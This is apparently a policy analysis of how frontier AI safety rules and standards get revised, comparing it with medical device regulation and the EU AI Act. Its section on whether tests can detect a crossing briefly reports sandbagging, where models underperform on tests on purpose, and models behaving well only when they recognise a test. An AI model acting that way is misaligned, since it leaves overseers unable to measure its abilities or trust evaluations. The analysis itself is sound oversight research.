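Critics noticed within hours that scores from different companies are not comparable. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, explains that Anthropic's models divide text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, and that smaller tokens are easier to predict. Suppose two models predict a 6,000-character passage equally well, each with a total log-loss of 960. One divides the passage into 1,200 tokens and scores 0.80 per token. The other divides it into 1,500 and scores 0.64, which would put it past the window where Pachocki expects new abilities. OpenAI staff replied that adjusting for this is not hard, and the arithmetic is simple, since dividing the total by the number of characters gives both models 0.16. The developers would still have to agree on a test text that none of them had trained on, and on how much of it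 should be code.

A deeper problem is that perplexity measures only pretraining. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, though they were released almost three years apart. Apart from the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from training after pretraining and from teaching models to reason at length. In June 2025, OpenAI announced that its models were approaching the High threshold for biology. A perplexity limit based on GPT-4 might have caught GPT-4.5, but it would have missed most of the progress that brought OpenAI's models closer to that threshold.

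O'Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, objects that a model's skill at predicting text doesn't indicate what it will do with access to real systems. He prefers to test whether models complete dangerous tasks and respect limits on their access. Those tests measure the danger more directly, but they cover only the tasks someone has thought of, which is why Pachocki wants a general measure.

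Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, argued that a developer could easily make its score worse while barely reducing the abilities it cares about. Davidmanheim agreed that deliberate sabotage would be easy, but thought most other measures would be easier to game. Stein-Perlman's other criticisms apply to any limit on what a model can do. He argued that researchers would keep finding better training methods while they waited at the limit, so capabilities could jump as soon as the limit rose or the agreement collapsed. He also doubted that anyone could soon produce strong evidence that continuing is safe. He preferred to cap the computing power that developers use, or to require a delay before they deploy new models.

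A METR employee, speaking personally in a post that Don't Worry About the Vase reproduces, argued that a score that reflects better methods is more informative than a count of chips, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. The blog suggests first following scores within one company's family of models, which avoids most of the tokenizer problem. Even then, the curve may not be exact. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that its shape is partly an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI concedes that it had little held-out data.

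These objections matter more if the score can stop a training run than if it only requires developers to review their safety frameworks. Wrongly stopping a run could cost a developer hundreds of millions of dollars, and a company that faked its score would gain a lead over rivals that obeyed the limit. An unnecessary review would only take some staff time. Perplexity is probably good enough to prompt a review, especially alongside a measure that captures later training, but it isn't ready to serve as the only limit on development.

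### Whether tests can detect a crossing

Capability triggers also depend on tests that keep working as models improve, and many tests soon stop being useful. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, in March 2026, people could solve every environment in it and the leading models scored below 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%. A standard that used a score on that test as its threshold in March would have needed a new threshold before the end of the year, much less time than the electrical code takes to collect and vote on proposals. Once a model has a perfect score, the test can't distinguish it from a much stronger successor.

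New tests have problems too. OpenAI's replacement for ExploitBench avoided flaws that might have been in Astra's training data, but it had only 20 items. If a model succeeds on 10 of 20, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. A test this small can show a large gap between two models, but not whether one has just crossed a 50% threshold. Expert assessments like those on the browser and operating system are more convincing, but they take longer and depend on who the experts are.

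Testers may also fail to bring out everything a model can do (under-elicitation). GPT-6.2 Astra got a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, but 70.3% with the standard setup. A tester who used only the standard setup would have underestimated it by about 30 points. Passing a fair test shows that a model has an ability, but a model that has the ability may still fail if the tester uses the wrong tools. OpenAI was therefore right to act when it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, instead of waiting for proof.

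A model might also do badly on a test on purpose. The OpenAI framework calls this sandbagging and tells staff either to find a test that overcomes it or to assume a cautious upper estimate of the model's ability. Following that instruction gets harder when models can tell they are being tested, which Pachocki expects them to do more often as they improve. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, more tests of the same kind will not reveal the problem.

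METR raised a similar doubt in its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in October 2026. It examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. But it called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The review is more about a model's behaviour than about any capability threshold. Still, if safety depends mainly on models' limited abilities, a developer that fails to notice when those abilities have grown has little else to rely on.

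Missed crossings add up to delay. Suppose a developer tests every T months and each test has a probability d of detecting that a model has crossed the threshold. The average time from crossing to detection is

T/2 + T(1 − d)/d.

The delay before detection is under two months with quarterly tests that detect nine crossings in ten. If the tests detect only half, the delay rises to four and a half months, or nine months if they are run half-yearly. The formula assumes that earlier misses don't affect a test's chance of detecting the crossing. This is optimistic, because a badly designed test will probably miss the same ability again. Drafting and adopting the revision take further time.

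### Who declares that a model has crossed

At OpenAI, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group assesses the evidence and recommends safeguards. It also considers whether new research justifies changing the framework. The company's leadership can approve or reject the group's recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. OpenAI therefore decides for itself whether a model has crossed a threshold, even though such a finding would delay releases and require extra safeguards.

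A developer's interests can differ greatly from the public's. Suppose a model could cause $100 billion of damage, including $5 billion to the developer, and holding the model back would cost the developer $500 million. Considering only its own losses, the developer should hold the model back if it puts the chance of the damage above 10%. For society as a whole, holding it back is worthwhile if the chance is above 0.5%. Between those figures, an honest executive who thinks only of shareholders would find reasons to say that the model hasn't crossed the threshold.

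OpenAI declared Astra Critical and accepted weeks of delay as a result, which counts against the most cynical view of company thresholds. But the company was under unusual scrutiny after a recent, embarrassing break-in, and announcing that a model is exceptionally good at hacking also advertises it. One declaration in those conditions is weak evidence of what a developer would do when a finding might delay it by a year.

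Developers have begun to let outsiders assess their models from inside the company. In November 2026 OpenAI brought in four organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) to assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols for resolving disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing results. Anthropic has also started to work with embedded evaluators. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by its chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposes legislation that would include embedded evaluators, outside audits and speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves. Embedded evaluators make it harder for a company to hide that a model has crossed a threshold, but their access doesn't settle who decides if they think a model has crossed one and the company disagrees.

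Shared limits would reduce one disadvantage of declaring honestly, because a company that stopped would no longer lose ground to rivals that carried on. They would also give companies more to gain from a false score, since a company that secretly passed the limit would be ahead of everyone who respected it. For a perplexity limit, an independent body could keep the test text secret and measure each developer's models itself. For dangerous abilities such as hacking, outside evaluators could be allowed to declare that they cannot rule out that a model has crossed the limit. That declaration should be enough to open a review of the framework, even if the decision to halt development requires stronger evidence and a right of appeal.

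## Keeping legal duties stable and revising the technical detail: medical devices

Some regulators and lawyers would have the legislature set general duties, such as a duty to make a product safe, and seldom change them. Engineers would write the tests and limits that show whether a product meets those duties, and a regulator could replace the tests and limits without going back to the legislature. These regulators and lawyers think that asking how often to revise a standard is the wrong question, because it treats the law and the technical detail as one text.

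This approach is attractive mainly because a general duty covers hazards that nobody foresaw. If hackers find a way into a heart monitor, the maker already has a duty to deal with it, even if no standard mentions hacking. The United States and Europe have regulated medical devices roughly this way for decades, so there is a long record to examine.

### How the FDA changes editions

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before companies can sell them. A company can support its application by declaring that its device meets a standard the FDA has recognised, meaning that the agency has formally found all or part of the standard suitable for this purpose. The FDA's *Appropriate Use of Voluntary Consensus Standards in Premarket Submissions for Medical Devices* (2018) explains that standards are voluntary unless a regulation incorporates them, so a company can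 offer other evidence instead. Meeting a standard usually satisfies only part of what the law requires, and filing a false declaration is illegal.

The FDA recognises a specific version of a standard, much as a law might cite a dated version. It doesn't recognise new versions automatically, but it can switch to one by updating a list, without a change to the statute. It usually updates the list at least twice a year. The agency also lets makers of medical X-ray equipment meet some of its radiation rules by declaring that they conform to equivalent international standards, as FDA guidance on that equipment explains.

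When the FDA recognises a new version of a standard, it sets a transition period with a published end date. Until then, makers can declare conformity to either version, so a company halfway through its tests doesn't have to start again. If a standard changes while the FDA is reviewing an application, the agency normally continues with the old version. Before the rest of the new version takes effect, it can still ask the maker to meet any parts that address a new safety problem, or to supply other evidence on that problem.

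Devices already on the market stay legal when the standard changes. The FDA can also change when a transition period ends. It extended the transition periods for two standards in an update to its list of recognized standards around late 2022. On another occasion, it restored recognition of older standards for MRI scanners, lasers and X-ray equipment without giving an end date, according to Owings in *FDA Releases Modifications to the List of Recognized Standards*.

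### Harmonised standards in Europe

The EU's 2017 medical device regulation sets general requirements for safety and performance. The European Commission asks the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards that show how to meet them. It reviews the results and lists the ones it accepts, called harmonised standards, in the EU's Official Journal. If a device conforms to a harmonised standard, the law presumes that it meets the requirements the standard covers.

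The regulation also refers to the "state of the art", so a new edition of a standard can matter before the Commission lists it. UL (2023), a product testing company, advised makers to use the latest European version of the main electrical safety standard or to analyse how their device departs from it. This speeds up the use of new knowledge, but makers can't look up the date when the old edition stops being good enough. The FDA's system gives them that certainty but involves a long wait.

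### How long the detail lasts

Two standards cover much of medical device safety. IEC 60601-1 sets general safety requirements for medical electrical equipment and is the basis for separate standards on more than 100 technologies, such as ventilators and heart monitors. ISO 14971 sets out how a manufacturer should identify, estimate and control the risks of any device.

The first edition of IEC 60601-1 appeared in 1977, the second in 1988 and the third in 2005, and IEC (2026) plans to publish the fourth in 2030. The gaps between editions are 11, 17 and 25 years, although amendments in 2012 and 2020 updated the third edition. Editions of ISO 14971 came out in 2000, 2007 and 2019, with gaps of 7 and 12 years.

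The next table shows how long the two most recent changes took to become binding, meaning that the FDA stopped accepting declarations to the older text. The ISO dates come from Johner Institute's *Third edition of ISO 14971* and RAPS's *FDA recognizes new version of ISO 14971*. The IEC amendment's publication date comes from course notes by RCET, an Indian engineering college, and its FDA date comes from *Effective dates*, a list on a compliance site.

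| Change | Time since the previous edition or amendment | Published | Older text accepted until | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 14971, third edition | 12 years | December 2019 | 25 December 2022 | 36 months |
| IEC 60601-1, Amendment 2 | 8 years | 20 August 2020 | 17 December 2023 | 40 months |

By comparison, Minnesota began enforcing the latest electrical code about eleven months after its publication. The device figures are upper limits, because makers could use the new ISO text as soon as the FDA recognised it, in the month it was published. The IEC amendment first needed an American version, which came out on 18 March 2022, according to UL's *Publication of National Versions of 60601-1 Standards* (2022). The wait for that version accounts for 19 of the 40 months. The third edition took longer. It was published in 2005, and Medtech Insight's *Third edition of IEC 60601 recognized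 by FDA* (2010) appeared in March 2010, more than four years later. The RCET notes identify no official European transition date for Amendment 2 as of September 2025, five years after its publication.

The fourth edition is slow partly because many other standards depend on it. In Compliance Magazine's *The IEC 60601 Family of Standards and the 4th Edition* explains that a change to one general requirement can force changes in many device standards. Twelve working groups are writing the new edition from a plan issued in May 2020. It was once due in 2029, according to the *IEC 60601 Ed.4 Architecture Document*, an overview from Japan's device regulator, PMDA. The overview also records that Japan had asked for a reasonable publication schedule. The first device standard to match the new edition is expected in 2032, two years after the edition itself.

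If the FDA again switches to the new version 40 months after publication, a lesson that just missed Amendment 2 in 2020 could take until 2033 to become binding through the general standard. So the technical detail can be very hard to replace, even though it is supposed to be the easy part. The EU rewrote its device law in 2017, midway through the life of the standard's third edition.

The system works better than these dates suggest because regulators can add a small document without waiting for a large standard to be revised. The fourth edition of IEC 60601-1 will add cybersecurity, but the FDA has already recognised a separate text on managing security risks after sale, AAMI TIR97, alongside the 2019 edition of ISO 14971. Similarly, the IEC set up several projects on AI in medical equipment in 2023 and expected the first publications in 2026, four years before the fourth edition.

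Separate documents can contradict each other, and manufacturers have to keep track of them all. For that reason, the fourth edition will bring the existing standards on alarms, usability, home care and several other subjects into the general text. It will probably be more consistent, but any later change to the alarm requirements may then have to go through the document in the family that is largest and slowest to revise.

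### From an injury to a changed rule

An injury can lead to a change in the product, a recall and a revised standard, at very different speeds. A US maker that learns its device may have caused a death or serious injury normally has 30 days to report it to the FDA. ISO 14971 also requires makers to collect information after sale and reconsider their risk analysis in light of it, so a maker should fix its own product first. A recall can follow for devices already in use. The standard changes only when someone persuades a committee or a regulator to act on the evidence.

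In the 1980s and early 1990s, several children died after people plugged the exposed metal pins of monitor leads into live power cords or wall sockets. The FDA warned hospitals about the leads in 1993, proposed a mandatory standard in 1995 and issued it in May 1997. The rule, Part 898 of the FDA's regulations, required lead connectors to meet one clause of what is now IEC 60601-1. It applied from May 1998 to leads for the highest-risk equipment, including breathing monitors, and from May 2000 to the rest. The hazard was simple and the remedy was a better plug, but more than four years passed between the warning and the date the rule first applied.

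A voluntary clause had not removed the dangerous leads from hospitals. The FDA fixed this by writing the clause into law, using a dated reference to the 1988 edition and its amendments. Legal duties and technical detail are therefore less separate in practice than in theory. When a hazard is lethal and the remedy is known, a regulator has good reason to make the detail mandatory, even though it will then be harder to update.

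Many injuries are never reported. In 1986 the General Accounting Office, which audits the US government for Congress, found that hospitals reported fewer than 1% of their device problems to the FDA. Congress responded in 1990 by requiring hospitals to report deaths and serious injuries. The 1% figure is old, and it doesn't measure how often a reported injury fails to change a standard. But at that rate, a standards committee relying on official reports would have seen very little of the evidence.

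### Approving software updates in advance

AI creates a problem for device makers that replaceable standards don't solve. They may want to retrain a model several times a year, but a significant change to a device can require a new application to the FDA each time. Since December 2022, US law has explicitly allowed the agency to approve a predetermined change control plan instead. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) describes the approach as combining a specification of the changes a maker expects with a protocol for making them safely, supported by monitoring in real use. Once the FDA approves the plan, the maker can release any update that stays within it.

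A hypothetical program looks for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. The maker tests it on 1,000 X-rays kept out of all training, 200 of which show a collapsed lung. The version the FDA authorises finds 180 of the 200 and raises false alarms on 80 of the other 800. The plan lets the maker retrain the program on X-rays from more hospitals. Each new version must find at least 180 cases with at most 80 false alarms, and do no worse than the authorised version on images from any make of scanner.

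| Proposed update | Collapsed lungs found | False alarms | Result under the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised version | 180 of 200 | 80 of 800 | In use |
| Retrained on ten more hospitals | 186 | 74 | Release, if it also passes for each make of scanner |
| Retrained to be more sensitive | 191 | 97 | Keep the old version or apply to the FDA |
| Also detects pneumonia | 186 | 74 | Apply to the FDA, because the purpose has changed |

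The third version might well be better for patients, since it finds 11 more collapsed lungs, though it also raises 17 more false alarms. The maker can't decide that alone, because the plan specifies in advance which trade-offs need a regulator's judgement.

If the plan compared each version with the previous one and allowed it to find two fewer cases, ten updates could lower the total from 180 to 160 without breaking the rule. Comparing every version with the authorised one prevents this. A good plan would also limit the number of attempts or require fresh X-rays, because a worse version can pass by luck. If a slightly worse version has a 10% chance of passing and the maker tries ten such versions with independent results, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

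A plan can't cover a change that nobody described in it, or a failure that its tests don't measure. It also does little for people who have learned to work with the old version. Ferrario and Hatherley point out that an update can stay within the permitted limits and still leave users relying on the system wrongly. A radiologist may know that the program misses small collapses near the top of the lung, and check there herself. If the new version catches those but misses some lower down, it can find more collapses overall while her habit becomes useless. Ferrario and Hatherley propose telling users about a change only when it passes a threshold of importance, because telling them about every change would overwhelm them.

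The EU AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems. A maker must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification", a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. Both schemes suit products with a narrow purpose, whose makers can list the likely changes. An AI developer could use such a plan for routine updates to a released model. The plan would suit a new frontier model poorly, because the model may gain abilities that nobody listed and has no single purpose to test it against.

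### The AI Act without its standards

The AI Act's high-risk rules closely follow the device system. They cover AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products, including medical devices, and AI for sensitive uses listed in an annex. The Act sets general requirements on matters such as risk management, accuracy and human oversight. Harmonised standards are supposed to specify what these requirements mean in practice, and a system that conforms to the standards gets the same presumption of compliance as a conforming medical device.

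The law was in place long before the standards. European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission requested the standards in May 2023 and that CEN and CENELEC missed both the original deadline of April 2025 and the extended deadline of August 2025. The first harmonised standard, EN 18286, covers how organisations that supply AI systems should manage quality. The Commission announced its listing in the Official Journal on 19 October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). That was 41 months after the request, and the other standards were still in development. At the slower of the two rates given earlier, a doubling every eight months, the length of task that AI systems can complete would double about five times in 41 months.

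No harmonised standard was available on 2 August 2026, when the high-risk duties were due to start applying. Six days earlier, an amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), had come into force and postponed the duties.

| High-risk systems | Original start | New start | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive uses listed in the Act | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
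| AI in regulated products, including medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

The amending law attributes the delay partly to late standards and the late appointment of national authorities. It warns that without standards or other guidance, countries may interpret the same duty differently. The Commission had wanted the duties to start when the supporting documents were ready, with a final deadline. Legislators chose fixed dates instead, as A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains. Fixed dates are easier to plan for, and they prevent a slow committee from determining when the duties begin. But most of the standards may still be missing in December 2027, and legislators may then postpone the duties again.

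Postponement also lets more systems avoid the duties altogether. If a maker lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the start date, a grace period lets it keep selling that model afterwards without further certification, unless the design changes significantly. Makers therefore have a reason not to improve their exempt systems. California's protection for approved house designs has the same fault.

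Raposo (2026), who criticises the Act's burden on high-risk systems, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes are "more cosmetic than real" and have only given the EU more time. If she is right that the duties are excessive, better standards will not fix that, because standards can only set out how to meet the duties.

The duties didn't stay stable either. While amending the Act, legislators banned AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, and those that make child sexual abuse material. The amending law gives the wide use of such systems since 2024 as the reason. Legislators also replaced a duty to ensure that staff understand AI with a weaker one to support their learning, and narrowed the definition of a safety component. They made these changes to the general layer within two years, although one of its supposed advantages is that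 it doesn't have to be reopened.

The FDA can regulate medical devices without a current standard because its reviewers can judge other evidence. The EU had far fewer alternatives to standards for AI. The AI Act lets the Commission write its own technical rules, known as common specifications, but these were also late, according to the amending law. For the general-purpose models closest to frontier AI, the Commission had not requested standards by October 2026, and it relies on a Code of Practice that carries no presumption of compliance. Anyone who copies this approach for frontier AI needs a regulator that can assess models before standards exist, since a lack of standards is likely to be normal.

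### Whether anyone can enforce a vague duty

A company can easily comply with a duty to be "safe" if it is allowed to define the word. A court may hesitate to punish a company for breaking a duty that experts interpret in several reasonable ways. A vague duty also hurts careful developers, who can't tell how much testing is enough and may spend more than rivals who do the minimum.

Device regulators deal with this partly by making the company prove that it has met its duties before it can sell. An unclear duty favours the company when the regulator must prove a breach afterwards, but when the company needs permission first, doubt delays its product and gives it a reason to produce evidence. The objection is therefore much stronger against an AI law that lets developers release models without permission than against device law.

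The detailed standard may be vague too. ISO 14971 describes how to manage risk but doesn't list pass marks for a device's tests. When a standard contains both a test method and a single set of pass marks fixed in advance, the FDA generally accepts a declaration that the maker followed it, without the test data. When the pass marks are missing, the agency expects a summary of the results and an explanation of how the maker judged them. Many current AI safety rules also describe a process, so a developer's declaration that it has followed one should count for little without the results.

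### Who controls the committees

If the detail decides what the law means in practice, the unelected people who write it have a lot of power. A campaign group complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions, about the committee writing the AI Act's standards. According to the Ombudsman's letter opening the inquiry, the group objected that the committee's members, the interests they represent and the minutes of their meetings were not public, and argued that large technology companies dominated the work.

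In a January reply to questions about the process, the European Commission (2025) said that it was "not responsible for the content" the standards bodies produce, and that it could only review finished standards and decide whether to endorse them. On 25 November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) found no maladministration and concluded that the Commission does review the substance of standards before approving them. But the Ombudsman stressed the importance of transparency and suggested ways to improve it.

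The finding rebuts the criticism that no public official checks the standards, but it doesn't show that the check works under pressure. If the Commission rejects a standard that is already a year and a half late, companies face another long wait and legislators may have to postpone the duties again, so the Commission has a strong reason to accept a mediocre text. The FDA is in a better position because it can recognise only some clauses of a standard, and manufacturers can still apply with different evidence while the committee revises the standard.

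Public control would be stronger if it began before the final vote. The Commission could make its requests for standards conditional on publishing the minutes and the members' names, employers and funding. It could also give written reasons when it endorses a standard, including its answers to the main objections. Outsiders could then see whether a company had weakened a test that its own products must pass, and none of these steps has to take long.

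## How frontier AI safety rules are revised now, and in which direction

Between April and July 2026, Anthropic revised its safety framework four times. When a developer revises its rules this quickly, the main concerns are whether the changes loosen them and whether outsiders can tell. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced individual changes across twelve revisions by seven developers. Three quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened or removed them. When developers published accounts of their revisions, those accounts clearly identified only 36% of the changes.

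### The duties in force

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to large frontier developers. In Europe, a developer can sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that it complies with the AI Act. Developers' own frameworks also contain revision clauses. In the table, the entry for Anthropic's main policy is based on its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), and the other three entries are based on Zhu.

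| Instrument | When the duty applies | Who decides on the text | What the developer must supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | An assessment at least every 12 months; further duties at each update | The developer | A changelog saying how and why the framework changed; the update itself, to the EU's AI Office within five business days |
| California's SB 53 | After any "material modification" | The developer | The new text and a justification, published within 30 days |
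| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Whenever Anthropic changes the policy | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose; the board approves in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body | The new text by the day it takes effect, with the differences recorded in a changelog |
| Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework | After any material update | Anthropic | A changelog with justifications, within 30 days |

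The EU's twelve-month rule requires a review but not a revision. SB 53 doesn't define a "material modification", so the developer judges, at least at first, whether it owes the public a justification. OpenAI's framework also leaves revision to the company. AI companies signed the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments, in September 2026. Its deadline of 31 January 2027, reported by Reuters, is for a first set of minimum standards on internal controls, not for a revision.

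Under SB 53, California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own safety framework, although it is still unclear what counts as a violation (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). The fine encourages developers to keep their commitments, but also to make fewer of them. A developer that expects to miss a commitment can loosen it first, publish a justification and stay within the law.

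A legal minimum can also become the norm, even for a company that had promised more frequent reviews. Microsoft's 2025 framework promised a discussion every six months of how to improve the text. In February 2026 the company changed this to at least every twelve months, saying in its changelog that it was aligning the schedule with "regulatory obligations". The EU's twelve-month rule is probably one of them.

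Anthropic once tied review of its safety policy to progress in its models. In version 2.1, from March 2025, it promised to reconsider the whole list of capability thresholds whenever it moved up to a stronger set of safeguards. The clause on policy changes in version 3.4 doesn't include that promise.

### Anthropic's nine versions

Anthropic has revised its framework more often than any other developer. The dates below come from the version list on its website.

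| Version | In effect from | Days since the previous version | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | – | First version |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | 392 | Less prescriptive rules for tests and safeguards; a new threshold for AI research |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | 167 | A new threshold for help to state weapons programmes; the AI research threshold split in two |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | 44 | More kinds of insider excluded from a security standard |
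| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | 286 | Complete rewrite |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | 37 | AI research threshold reworded |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | 27 | The Trust may request outside review of risk reports |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | 27 | Threshold for novel weapons reworded |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | 43 | AI research threshold reworded again; fewer staff guaranteed the unredacted risk reports |

The eight revisions came 128 days apart on average, and the four after the rewrite came 34 days apart. Version 3.4 was still current in mid-November 2026.

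Other developers revise their frameworks less often. OpenAI issued a trial version in December 2023 and a second version in April 2025, and since the Hugging Face break-in it has promised another rewrite. Google DeepMind has revised its framework every seven to nine months. Five of the twelve developers in Zhu's collection (Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic and Nvidia) had not issued a second numbered or dated version by September 2026, though all five frameworks date from February 2025 or earlier. A great deal has happened in AI since then, but these developers may have reviewed their texts and found nothing to change.

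### Thresholds that moved

Anthropic changed two of the thresholds in its policy shortly before it reported how close its models were to them. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (The Next Web, 2026), an article on the risk report that Anthropic published in August, compares the old and new wording. The threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" dangerous groups, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. According to the report, Anthropic's models may give significant help to such groups but don't meet the new threshold. Under the old wording, Anthropic would have found it much harder to say that its models fell short.

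The new wording describes a team with millions of dollars who could use the model to design and deploy a weapon, and who would otherwise have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. This is more precise than "significantly help" and easier for testers to apply. But it could also be more permissive, and the changelog's only comment is that the revision would "better track the threat model of concern". The practical effect of the change is probably modest, because crossing the threshold would have committed Anthropic to extending its existing protections to more kinds of use.

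The threshold for automated AI research has changed more often. In version 3.0, one way to cross it was for AI to compress two years of earlier progress into one. Version 3.1 clarified that this meant doubling the overall pace of progress, not just the productivity of researchers, which is easier to double. Under version 3.4, the threshold isn't crossed if a chip shortage would have halved the pace of progress and AI tools double it back to its earlier level. Anthropic reasons that progress might then continue at the same rate, whereas the threshold is meant to detect the start of a runaway acceleration. That aim is coherent, but it means the same model could be above or below the threshold depending on the supply of chips.

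Anthropic made these edits as its models approached the limits. Two weeks before version 3.0, it wrote that it was "becoming increasingly difficult" to rule out that its newest model had crossed the AI research threshold. By August it reported that AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. It also narrowed a security standard in version 2.2 in the same month that it first released models with the matching level of protection. This timing doesn't prove a motive, because people also find flaws in a definition when they first have to apply it. Anthropic gave a reason for each change.

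thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a review by the author of the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, considers the new weapons threshold reasonable as a main scenario but worries that it ignores other routes to the same harm. He now expects that if a model technically crosses a threshold in a way that looks harmless, the developer will change the threshold or find a way around it. He also expects developers to act if a model is obviously dangerous but falls below the line. He accepts that companies must sometimes relax their rules, since nobody would write strict rules that could never be relaxed. But he wants a much higher bar for changes made when a decision is pending, and wants companies to bear some cost to honour a commitment even when they have come to think it silly.

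### Counting the silent changes

To find out how typical these examples are, Zhu collected 43 published versions of the twelve developers' frameworks and every changelog, announcement or marked-up copy that came with them. Seven developers had issued more than one version. Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions commitment by commitment, producing 710 entries.

A commitment here is any statement that the developer will, intends to or may do something. A change is material if it alters the commitment's scope, its threshold, who must act, how strong the obligation is, what the developer must disclose or what follows from a test result. Rewording at the same strength doesn't count. Zhu classed a change as announced if someone who had only the developer's own account of the revision would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction. A change was partly announced if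 the account named the commitment or its general subject but didn't state the direction or substance of the change, and silent if the account didn't mention it even in general terms.

| Developer | Earlier commitment | Later version | Developer's account | Zhu's classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Not to release a high-risk model externally | May deploy one if safeguards reduce the risk to moderate | The changelog states the change | Announced |
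| Google DeepMind | Threshold where AI speeds up AI progress substantially, "e.g. 2x", from 2020–2024 rates | Substantial acceleration from "historical rates" | The company reports that it "sharpened" its thresholds | Partly announced |
| OpenAI | To continue enabling external research and government access | Outside evaluation at OpenAI's discretion | None of the twelve changelog items mentions it | Silent |
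| Anthropic | To keep a list of further capabilities that may need stronger safeguards | Nothing equivalent | No mention | Silent |
| xAI | A dishonesty rate below one in two on a test called MASK | A general criterion without a number | No account published | No account |

Developers published an account of what changed for eight of the twelve revisions. Those eight revisions contained 392 material changes, of which the developers announced 140, partly announced 134 and left out 118. The share of changes made silently is 64% if partly announced changes are included (Zhu's strict reading) and 30% if they are not (the lenient reading). xAI made the other four revisions and published no account of any of them.

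| Revision | Material changes | Of which new commitments | Silent, strict reading | Silent, lenient reading | Share of changes to existing commitments that weaken or remove them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 22 | 56% | 15% | 82% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 26 | 67% | 31% | 93% |
| OpenAI trial version to 2 | 42 | 10 | 57% | 24% | 94% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 8 | 75% | 41% | 74% |
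| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 11 | 48% | 11% | 38% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 57 | 67% | 42% | 46% |
| Microsoft 2025 to 2026 | 21 | 8 | 86% | 62% | 69% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 9 | 71% | 25% | 73% |
| xAI, four revisions | 88 | 22 | No account | No account | 65% |

Longer accounts of a revision don't seem to be much more complete. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 ran to more than 14,000 words and identified 28 of the 86 changes. Google DeepMind's account of its latest revision identified 14 of 27 in 358 words. Accounts with more separate items tended to leave out less, but eight revisions are too few to establish that, and the pattern almost disappears after adjusting for the number of changes. Itemised changelogs were also slightly more complete than prose announcements, but the difference could easily be chance.

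A redline, a copy of the document that marks every edit, shows changes much better than a changelog or website entry. Anthropic has published redlines for five of its eight revisions, but not for version 3.0, the largest revision Zhu traced. Zhu found five material changes in version 3.1, all marked in the redline, but two of them were not identified in the changelog or website entry. Anthropic described the revision as mostly clarification, while Zhu classified four of the changes as weakenings. Both descriptions can be fair, because choosing the looser of two readings of an ambiguous sentence clarifies the text and also weakens it.

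Developers have also replaced nine files without changing the version label. Most of the differences were trivial, such as a corrected surname. But in March 2025 Meta posted a new copy of version 1.1 of its framework with two material changes. One narrowed the scope to exclude models that only matched the most capable existing ones.

The strict figure is more reliable than the lenient one. When Zhu re-examined the disputed entries after further rounds of coding, the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%, but the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. The lenient rate is less stable because people can reasonably disagree about whether a vague line in a changelog mentions a particular change. Both rates are lower when counted by section of the document instead of by commitment, with 49% of changed sections missing from the changelog on the strict reading and 20% on the lenient one.

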